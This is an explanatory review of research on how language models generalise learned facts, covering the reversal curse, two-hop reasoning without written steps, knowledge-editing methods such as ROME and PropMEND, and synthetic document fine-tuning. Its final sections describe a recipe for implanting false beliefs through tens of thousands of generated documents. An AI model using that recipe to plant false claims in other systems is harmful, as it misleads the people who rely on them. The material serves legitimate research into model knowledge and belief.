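*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. The model reversed nearly all the celebrity facts it had in its prompt but almost none of those it had learned in fine-tuning.

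The test compared the probabilities that the fine-tuned model assigned to four names. The model scored near zero, although guessing would have scored 25%. It always gave higher probabilities to names it had been trained to predict, whatever the description. Unlike the multiple-choice test by Lin and colleagues, this test never listed the names in the prompt, so the model could not start from each name and work forwards.

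The difference was smaller when the facts formed part of a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones (dogs became "gruds") and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. After fine-tuning on these, the model reversed relations more often than chance, but it may have inferred the answers from other facts. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can guess that eagles are birds from the wings alone. The prompt still worked better than fine-tuning for reversals and for syllogisms, in which the model has to combine two statements. But the prompt hardly helped when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

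Lampinen and colleagues also prompted a model to write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences from the training documents, then added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than one with the original documents in its prompt. This is a practical way to teach a model more consequences, but it does not improve the model's ability to derive them from what it learned in training, because the reasoning was done in a prompt beforehand. The study used only one model, and the invented words in its tasks may have made them harder.

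Reasoning before answering is less reliable for reversals. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that training a model to think before it answers improved its use of learned facts, particularly when the answer took several steps. It also helped somewhat with the celebrity reversals, but putting the facts in the prompt worked best. A reversal has no intermediate step for the model to write down, because the answer depends on the one association the model can't recall.

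### One fact or two entries

Researchers disagree about what it would take to remove the reversal curse. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) showed that an ordinary network can learn the general rule for reversing facts when each person is represented by a single symbol with its own vector. After training on many facts in both directions, the network could reverse new facts that it had seen in only one direction. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. When each person instead had a two-token name, like a first and last name, the network failed completely.

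Wang and Sun attribute this to a difficulty with binding, which means connecting pieces of information that belong to the same thing. A network forms a representation of Bob in its lower layers when it reads his name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write his name. Nothing in ordinary training ensures that the two match. A second difficulty is that people with similar names activate some of the same neurons, so learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about the other. If α and β are the neuron activations for two people, and g_a and g_b the gradients for their representations a and b, a training step of size η changes the first representation by

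Δa = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α · β) g_b

The last term comes entirely from the other person and vanishes only if the activations don't overlap.

To address both difficulties, Wang and Sun built a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts the representation of the next concept instead of its name. It learned to reverse facts, and did much better with a memory layer that keeps different names apart. Adding only the memory layer to a standard network did not help, so the mismatch between reading and writing seems to be the main obstacle. But the researchers had to specify where in the network the concepts are, and the memory layer assumes that every name refers to a different thing, which they acknowledge would interfere with learning synonyms.

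Ma and colleagues kept the architecture the same and added an "identity bridge" to the training data. The bridge consists of sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob", which contain no information about who is married to whom. A simplified version of their matrix shows why this can help. The marriage fixes one entry at 1, the identity sentences fix two more, and x is the entry needed for the reverse question.

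| Output | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

These are the same numbers as for Alice, Raul and French. Training again favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, so the network sets x to 1 and fills in the missing answer. Without the identity sentences, only the marriage entry is fixed, and the norm is smallest when all the others are 0. Ma and colleagues prove that the network picks the correct wife with any number of couples, assuming that it represents "husband" and "wife" by exactly opposite vectors.

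They also tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with 100 invented couples. The model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, compared with none after training on the marriages alone. This worked with the wording "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" but not with "The name of Alice is Alice". With either wording, the model at first learned to copy the name in the question, giving Bob as the wife of Bob, and it never entirely stopped doing this.

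The result shows that an ordinary language model can avoid the reversal curse, but success depended on the length of the names. The model reversed nearly 100% of the facts when each person's name was a one-token number, about 50% with two-token names and 10% with three-token names. This partly supports Wang and Sun, whose ordinary network succeeded with single symbols, which are similar to one-token names.

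Other remedies train the model in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues train on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly.

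Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what a network has learned when such training works. They trained two models to restore hidden words, using a different method for each: BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, and Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right. On the celebrity facts, BERT got 86.4% of the reversals right and Gemma 45.0%. When they never hid the name that came first in a fact, so the model never had to predict it, both scores fell to 0%.

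Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for 20 facts with those for their reversals, and found them far apart. A network could still derive one from the other by a fixed operation, but then the vector from a fact to its reversal should have a recognisable form. A simple classifier could not distinguish this vector from one between two unrelated facts in Gemma, or from one between two facts about the same person in BERT. The researchers conclude that the networks store a fact and its reversal separately. However, the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated connection remains possible. The paper's two measurements also give conflicting results about which model groups facts more by person.

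The identity bridge slightly complicates this conclusion. Its sentences make the model predict Alice's name, but never from Bob's, so a model does not strictly need practice at the reverse question itself. No one seems to have checked whether the identity bridge or Wang and Sun's architecture produces a single shared entry. This matters for revision because correcting one of two entries for a fact may leave the other unchanged. The ripple effects of editing a fact raise the same problem.

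### Combining two facts

Many consequences of a fact also depend on a second fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" in separate documents, then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. The training data included questions that combined both facts for 450 such pairs, and the test used 243 other pairs. All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could generally combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

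The cause might have been where the network stored the facts. A text passes through the layers once, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to use his birthplace. But if facts were stored at random, the order would be right about half the time. The researchers also forced the right order by training facts like the marriage into lower layers and facts like the birthplace into higher ones, and the model still failed.

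Models did combine facts that appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. They also sometimes succeeded when one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on the favourite programming languages of fictitious people, then asked who had created a person's favourite language. In 17 experiments of this kind, Llama answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts from pretraining, so it would have answered roughly 64% correctly if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

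Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in Hay, the term that links the two facts. The model learns Hay as an output in one document and as an input in the other, and the two representations may not match. This is essentially the mismatch Wang and Sun describe. Writing out the steps solves the problem because the model outputs "Hay" and then takes it as input. A real programming language has appeared in both roles many times in pretraining, which might explain why one familiar fact helps, but Balesni and colleagues leave this open.

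Stronger models are better at combining facts they already know. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% and 18%, which rose to 60% and 34% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300. These added numbers contain no useful information, but they give the network more tokens over which to compute. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

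Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so he marked any answer containing it as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated its results. The improvement does not contradict the earlier failures, because his questions used well-known facts that, unlike newly added ones, have probably appeared in many training documents and in different orders.

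### From the principle to the case and back

A third experiment in *The Reversal Curse* trained Llama models on instructions instead of facts. In one set of training documents, the instructions put the question first, such as to answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". In another, they put the answer first, such as to answer with "Charlotte's Web" when asked that question. Berglund and colleagues included 1,000 examples of models following such instructions, then tested the models on 100 instructions without examples. The models followed over 80% of the question-first instructions but under 7% of the answer-first ones, a rate probably due to chance. Both versions state the same rule, but only the first puts the question before the answer, which is the order the model needs when it applies the rule.

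Documents often state a principle before the cases it covers, which is the less helpful order for applying it. A document that says "Deception includes cutting the axis of a sales chart" gives a model practice in going from the principle to a case. This should help it list examples of deception, but a model drawing a chart starts from the case and has to recognise that the principle applies. Similarly, in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, GPT-4o had learned descriptions of three chatbots but mostly could not identify them from their behaviour. A model may therefore have to learn the two directions separately.

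For deception, pretraining has probably taught much of the second direction already, because many texts show a distorted chart and then call it misleading. A new rule against deception then only has to connect with a concept the model can already recognise. This resembles the experiment with programming languages, in which one familiar fact made a second step possible. If the comparison holds, a principle stated in familiar terms should reach more of its consequences than one that depends on a newly invented category, but these experiments did not test that.

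To doubt the almanac's claim about the lighthouse, the model has to recall the almanac from the claim, which reverses the usual order, and then recall that the almanac is unreliable. The source-citing experiment by Khalifa and colleagues fits this analysis. Their model cited its sources well when the source's identifier came after every sentence, an order that trains a model to predict the source from the claim. But a real almanac usually gives its name once, before all of its claims.

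Written reasoning would help with the second step, but the model can't write down a source that it can't recall. If the principle is in the prompt, the almanac's name is there too, so the model could instead check whether the almanac made this claim, as models can work forwards from the options in a multiple-choice question. But the test for reinterpretation is a conversation that never mentions the almanac, where the model would first have to think of the almanac by itself.

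Developers can partly avoid the problem by writing some training texts that go from the principle to cases and others that go from a case to the principle. The method of Lampinen and colleagues could generate such texts automatically from a prompt that contains the principle and the relevant documents. For the almanac, the developer would need those documents, and could then correct the claims one by one instead.

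## Editing single facts and tracing what else should change

Knowledge editing corrects claims one at a time by changing a chosen fact in a model's weights while trying to leave everything else alone. A single fact is much narrower than a principle, but many of its consequences are easy to check, so editing one is a good way to test whether a change propagates. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy.

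Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). An edit replaces the object.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Most later work builds on ROME or uses it as a comparison. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the network three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes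 likely again, that state carries the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the network processes the last token of the subject's name. ROME edits also worked best there, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between locating a fact and editing it.

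ROME treats one matrix W in such an MLP as a memory. The matrix receives a key vector k, which represents the subject, and returns a value vector v, which holds what the network recalls about it, so Wk ≈ v. To move the Eiffel Tower, ROME first needs the tower's key. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", records the input to W at the last token each time, and averages the results to get k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that it remains a tower. Finally, ROME replaces W with

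Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other memories. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which is a matrix of rank one. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the tower's key now retrieves Rome. For any other key k, the output changes by

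Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction at the end measures how much k resembles the tower's key. It is 1 for the tower's own key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. If the fraction for another landmark's key were 0.3, that landmark's value would change by 30% as much as the tower's. At this layer, the edit therefore spreads to subjects with similar keys, whether or not the new fact implies anything about them.

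ROME did very well on the tests of the time. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with thousands of false statements and compared the probabilities of the new object and the old one. The new object was more probable in 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 40.4%. But the edited models also generated other false claims that fit the new one. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL produced text saying that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

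ROME's successors mostly keep the key-value memory and change how they write to it. MEMIT can insert many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit starts from a collection K₀ of keys whose values should stay the same and restricts the update Δ so that ΔK₀ = 0. For those keys, the fraction above is in effect zero. This protects old facts but does not update the consequences of the new one, and AlphaEdit does badly on tests of how deeply a model believes an implanted claim. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEdit as a component of its own method.

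### Moving the Eiffel Tower

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes what it should and nothing else. Five of its six question types apply to the tower.

| Type of question | Example for the tower | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy, formerly France |
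| Compositionality I (adds a fact about the new object) | Which river flows through the Eiffel Tower's city? | The Tiber, formerly the Seine |
| Compositionality II (starts from another subject) | In which city is the tower named after Gustave Eiffel? | Rome, formerly Paris |
| Subject aliasing | In which city is the Tour Eiffel? | Rome, formerly Paris |
| Relation specificity | What is the Eiffel Tower made of? | Iron, as before |

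The sixth type, preservation, applies to relations with several objects. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson should still be his sister.

Other consequences take more inference. The Louvre should stay in Paris, so directions from it to the tower should change from a short trip along the Seine to a journey of about 1,100 kilometres. The tower's time zone also depends on its city, but Paris and Rome keep the same time, so a correct answer about the time zone would not show that the edit had propagated.

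Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, on models with up to 20 billion weights. Average accuracy was only 38% to 66%, even though they counted only successful edits and questions about facts the model knew beforehand. The models answered at least 86.8% of alias questions correctly in every setting, but did much worse on most other types. On GPT-2, ROME scored about 38% on both kinds of compositionality and 27% on logical generalisation. It also scored only 38% on relation specificity, so the edits damaged many facts about the subject that should have stayed the same.

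Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. With Meta's first LLaMA model and randomly chosen facts, this scored 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME. In a sample of LLaMA's wrong answers, the model had declined to answer in 71% of cases with the prompt and 45% with ROME. ROME more often led the model to give a new wrong answer or produce unrelated text.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains, with questions that combine two to four facts. One asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, which should become the new answer.

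GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall every fact in the original chains and answered 40.5% of the questions before editing. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions. Writing out the steps raised the ROME-edited model's score to 19.9%, about half of what GPT-J achieved with its original facts. Writing out the steps helped more in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, where it generally allowed fine-tuned models to combine new facts. The edited facts may be harder for GPT-J to recall in the middle of its own reasoning than in the short prompts used to insert them.

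### Training a model or an editor to propagate

Huang and colleagues found the same problem in more recent tests of five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit, on RippleEdits with GPT-J. On average, the editors updated 63% of the related facts that should have changed and damaged 65% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit updated 67% and damaged 71%, so its protected keys apparently did not cover the facts closest to the edit. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key, as the rank-one formula would suggest, but this is only a correlation.

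One remedy is to work out an edit's consequences separately and edit those too. *ChainEdit* (2025) does this with logical rules. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) instead repeats ROME edits and reports that this raises accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 points.

In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) trained a hypernetwork, a network that produces changes to another network's weights, to propagate facts. It transforms the gradient from ordinary training on a new fact into an update to the language model's weights. The researchers then ask the updated model about the fact's consequences and adjust the hypernetwork to make the correct answers more likely. After many rounds, the hypernetwork should turn a plain statement into an update that also covers what follows from it.

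Liu and colleagues noticed that RippleEdits can make propagation look easier than it is. For nearly half of the test questions whose answers depended on the edit, the answer appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could succeed by repeating it. Further training on the fact raised a small Llama model's accuracy on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the rest. PropMEND reached 22.4% on those remaining questions, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. Many of them concerned obscure people and places that the model knew little about, which limits how well any method could do.

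The researchers therefore wrote a second test about well-known entities, with facts such as "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." and questions such as which currency his country of birth uses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. "New" means that the entity or relation was not in the hypernetwork's training data.

| Method | Nothing new | New entities | New relations | Both new |
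|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger hypernetwork and more data | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

Scaling up PropMEND made it almost perfect on familiar material but did not improve it when both the entity and the relation were new. The hypernetwork seems to have learned to propagate particular kinds of fact, with only a little general ability to propagate facts. Prompting still worked far better for unfamiliar consequences.

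In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) argues that models can already reason with an edited fact but that editing methods store it in the wrong form. To name the river in the Eiffel Tower's city, for example, a model must first represent that city internally. Shi found that models use this representation from the middle layers on, while fine-tuning mostly teaches them to output the new answer near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal state after a phrase like "the country of citizenship of" a person was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of cases before editing and only 38% after fine-tuning. When Shi replaced that state with the model's normal representation of the new country and changed nothing else, accuracy on two-step questions rose from below 30% to about 55%. This supports Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that a fact learned as an output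 may not match what the next step needs as an input.

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep), with L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

For the tower, h would be the model's internal state after reading "the city of the Eiffel Tower", and e would be the original model's state after "Rome" in the sentence "This is about Rome". Minimising L_read makes the first state resemble the second, so later steps can treat the phrase as if it were "Rome". L_keep preserves the corresponding states for other subjects, such as the Louvre.

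On 213 two-step questions whose answers did not appear in the edit, fine-tuning scored 30% on Qwen2.5-7B and LEGIBLE scored 71%. The model had answered only 54% of the same kind of question correctly with its original facts. Results on Llama 3 and Qwen3 were similar. LEGIBLE also preserved 66% of the facts about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 42% for fine-tuning, but it still changed a third of them. This is a strong result for chains in which a phrase stands for the edited object. But LEGIBLE may not help with directions from the Louvre to the tower, which require more than substituting one city for another.

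### Which consequences should follow

The triple in the tower example, (Eiffel Tower, city, Rome), does not specify whether someone moved the tower to Rome or it was always there. If someone moved it, Paris still built it for the World's Fair of 1889. If it was always in Rome, then Rome may have hosted the fair, or the fair in Paris may have had a different centrepiece. The edit does not determine which of these the model should believe.

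*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems of this kind. In one example, a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from another country, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing between such possibilities. Edits also usually come without a source or evidence, although a reasonable person would want to know who says that the tower is in Rome. Even with a source, two people with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact.

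Many consequences are also only probable. If biologists discover a species and report that it is a vertebrate, this should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong cannot measure whether a model changes its estimate by a reasonable amount.

A deeper objection is that a model may not have beliefs of its own to revise. It learned from text by many authors and may imitate different ones in different contexts, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few training steps on one sentence would lead a model to revise its beliefs rationally, because pretraining on a fixed body of text never required it to revise anything.

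To measure these failures against a definite standard, they built an artificial world in which the right degree of belief is known. They generated sentences about people and places from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with some properties depending on others. For example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. They trained a small language model with 83 million weights on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit to someone's education, the Bayesian model calculates the new probability of each occupation:

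P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

The sum runs over all schools. Suppose 60% of one school's graduates are politicians, compared with 5% at another. If an edit makes a model 95% certain that a person attended the first school, and the second is the only alternative, the model's probability that they are a politician should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 57%. A model that stayed at 5% would have failed to propagate the edit, and one that went to 100% would have gone too far.

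The researchers edited the language model by fine-tuning it with a rank-one change. The model learned the new fact every time, but when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, it gave the new answer in only 1% of cases. The average gap between its probabilities and the Bayesian ones on these questions grew from 0.34 to 0.59. The model also failed simple logic checks. In one case, it accepted a new fact about where someone had studied, but not the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

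### How far the objections reach

The philosophical objections do not excuse most of the failures on RippleEdits and MQuAKE. A tower in Rome is in Italy whatever happened in 1889, and an editing method that cannot get the model to conclude this has failed on a question with a clear answer. The same models did much better on the same questions when the new fact was in the prompt, which would be hard to explain if the questions had no right answers.

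Some of the ambiguity is avoidable. PropMEND accepts ordinary text, so an edit could state that engineers dismantled the tower and rebuilt it in Rome last year. This would settle what happened in 1889, which a triple leaves open, though no description could settle every consequence. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which distant facts an edit should affect.

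Shi's results partly answer the doubt about whether models have any mechanism for using a revised fact, because a model's existing reasoning can use the new entity in the next step once it is in the right internal form. But drawing a conclusion that follows with certainty from a fact is easier than adjusting many probabilities by the right amounts, which Shi did not test. The Bayesian experiment is weak evidence about this ability in large models, since Hase and colleagues used a very small model that had not learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Their choice of Bayesian model also matters, because a different one could, for example, let evidence about Harvard graduates affect expectations about Yale graduates.

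Hase and colleagues still consider editing necessary and hope it will eventually help control what models believe about moral values as well as facts. They contrast their view with a 2023 critique by Pinter and Elhadad, who argued against treating language models as editable stores of knowledge and recommended alternatives such as updating the documents a model can look up.

### Editing a rule or a principle

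A general rule is harder to edit than a fact because the edited rule has to work in cases that the edit does not list. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics. One edit changed the geometric mean of two numbers from √(ab) to √(a + b), so the mean of 16 and 9 became 5 instead of 12. Each rule was expressed as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. Causal tracing showed that formulas and descriptions depended most on early layers, while instances depended most on middle layers.

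ROME and MEMIT edited one form of the rule at a time, and they scored 9% to 20% on a measure of whether the model had adopted the rule consistently in all three forms. The new method edits all three, using different layers for instances than for the other two. The table compares MEMIT, an intermediate version of the new method, and the full method on Qwen2-7B.

| Edit | Consistent across forms | Correct on numerical instances |
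|---|---|---|
| One form at a time (MEMIT) | 20% | 40% |
| All three forms, same layers | 83% | 51% |
| All three forms, separate layers | 88% | 65% |

Most of the gain in consistency came from giving the editor all three forms, so the model did not have to derive one from another. The choice of layers mattered more for applying the rule to numbers. Even then, the model failed on about a third of instances.

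These rules are also easier to target with an edit than many principles, because each has a name that appears in questions about it. A question about the geometric mean contains the words "geometric mean", which gives the editor a key. The principle "The almanac is unreliable" also has a subject, but a question about the lighthouse does not mention the almanac. Unless the lighthouse's key happened to resemble the almanac's, a ROME edit to the almanac's key would therefore have little effect on the answer and achieve only repetition, the lowest of the four grades.

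The principle "Do not deceive" has no obvious subject. A request for a misleading sales chart may not contain the word "deceive", and it shares few words with a request for a fake review. An editor for principles would need a key that becomes active whenever the model detects deception, whatever the wording. Models may already have a representation of deception that could serve as this key, but experiments on named facts and rules do not show whether editing it would work.

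It is also much harder to determine which consequences should follow from a principle. The Bayesian standard still applies to the almanac, at least if someone knows which claims came from it and how much other support they have. Anyone building a benchmark for "do not deceive" would have to decide on the exceptions that the wording leaves out, and no database of facts contains those.

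## How deep an implanted belief goes

A one-line edit, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, leaves most of the related facts unspecified. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method behind the experiments with warning labels, fills them in. Researchers have mostly used SDF to implant single claims rather than principles, but they have examined the results unusually closely, so the results are good evidence of how far training can change what a model already believes.

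### From one claim to 40,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues start with what they call a universe context, several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. One of their false claims is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. The invented details in its universe context include an economist's discovery of the pattern in 2018, Stanford brain scans that explain it, and a Swiss hedge fund that used it to improve its predictions by 23%. A universe context can also answer questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

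A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It generates ideas for each type, writes the documents, then critiques and revises them. Producing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each costs around $80 with a small Claude model. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because a model trained only on the synthetic documents tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then use LoRA to fine-tune the target model on the mixture, training it to predict the next token as in pretraining.

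Slocum and colleagues varied most parts of this recipe. Documents worked better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly, but how realistic they looked made little difference. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough for the model to start endorsing a claim, though adding more continued to help with implausible claims.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts had produced them. At the lowest setting, a single prompt asked for paraphrases of the universe context. The model trained on those paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim about as well as the others, but it was much worse at applying the claim to related questions. In the Pangolin experiment, by contrast, paraphrases had helped GPT-3 follow a description that it could otherwise only recite.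 For an implanted claim, paraphrases seem to be enough for recall, but a model has to see the claim in many different contexts before it uses the claim elsewhere.

### Using the claim

Belief depth is how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues measure it by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts. For AlphaEdit, they split each universe context into single-sentence edits.

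To test whether a model used the implanted claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. The prompted models and the SDF models mostly used the implanted claims, except for the most implausible ones, while the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

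In one question, which did not mention Fibonacci, an imaginary university committee wanted to know whether finance students should take more psychology and neuroscience or concentrate on quantitative methods. The SDF model recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing the invented economist, the brain scans and the hedge fund. The AlphaEdit model weighed both options without mentioning the economist, the scans or the fund.

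The SDF model brought up the claim unprompted when it was relevant to a task, and changed its advice accordingly. Most edited models did less with the Eiffel Tower. But all the invented evidence in the SDF model's answer came from the universe context, so the model had recalled the story without working out anything new about it. Universe contexts also describe some of a claim's consequences, and 40,000 varied documents may well include cases close to the test questions. More impressively, belief in the false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

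Although its weights had not changed, the prompted model gave the committee almost the same answer as the SDF model. Using a claim widely therefore doesn't prove that a model has adopted it, because a model that is only following its prompt will do the same.

### Keeping the claim under challenge

When a second model argued against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions, prompted models often gave the claim up. SDF models usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model with details from the universe context. They also mostly failed to identify the claim as an error when Slocum and colleagues asked them to criticise a text that contained it. The researchers also told a model without SDF training to pretend that a claim was true. It answered simple questions as well as a believer would, but did poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.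 The SDF models passed that test, so they were probably not just pretending.

Success depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with. For the four classes of claim, the table shows how well the claims held up when challenged after SDF and whether a specially trained classifier could identify them as false from a model's activations.

| Class | Example | Under challenge | Classifier |
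|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed every claim |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Detected |

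The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions predicted SDF's success fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The original model's rating of the claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, was a much weaker predictor. Bayes' rule would lead us to expect something like this, because the same evidence leaves a claim less credible if it was less credible beforehand. But the model was not weighing the evidence carefully, since it also adopted plausible claims from documents labeled as false.

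A model can use an implanted egregious claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. SDF models were less likely to endorse egregious claims when a system prompt also asserted them, possibly because a model scrutinises a claim more when it is stated openly than when the model takes it for granted.

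### Thinking for longer

Neither instructions to think critically nor longer reasoning consistently weakened implanted beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. Slocum and colleagues tested whether these measures would help the model notice that an implanted claim clashes with everything else it knows, using two claims from each class except events after its training data. They told it to look for contradictions and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps, telling it to imagine it had a full working day, and forcing it to use a set number of tokens. In one answer about cakes, Qwen noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

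The model switched between the true claim and the false one in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. This makes sense if the model reasons by gathering whatever evidence it can recall. For gravity, that evidence is mostly established physics, while for an obscure event it may be mostly the synthetic documents.

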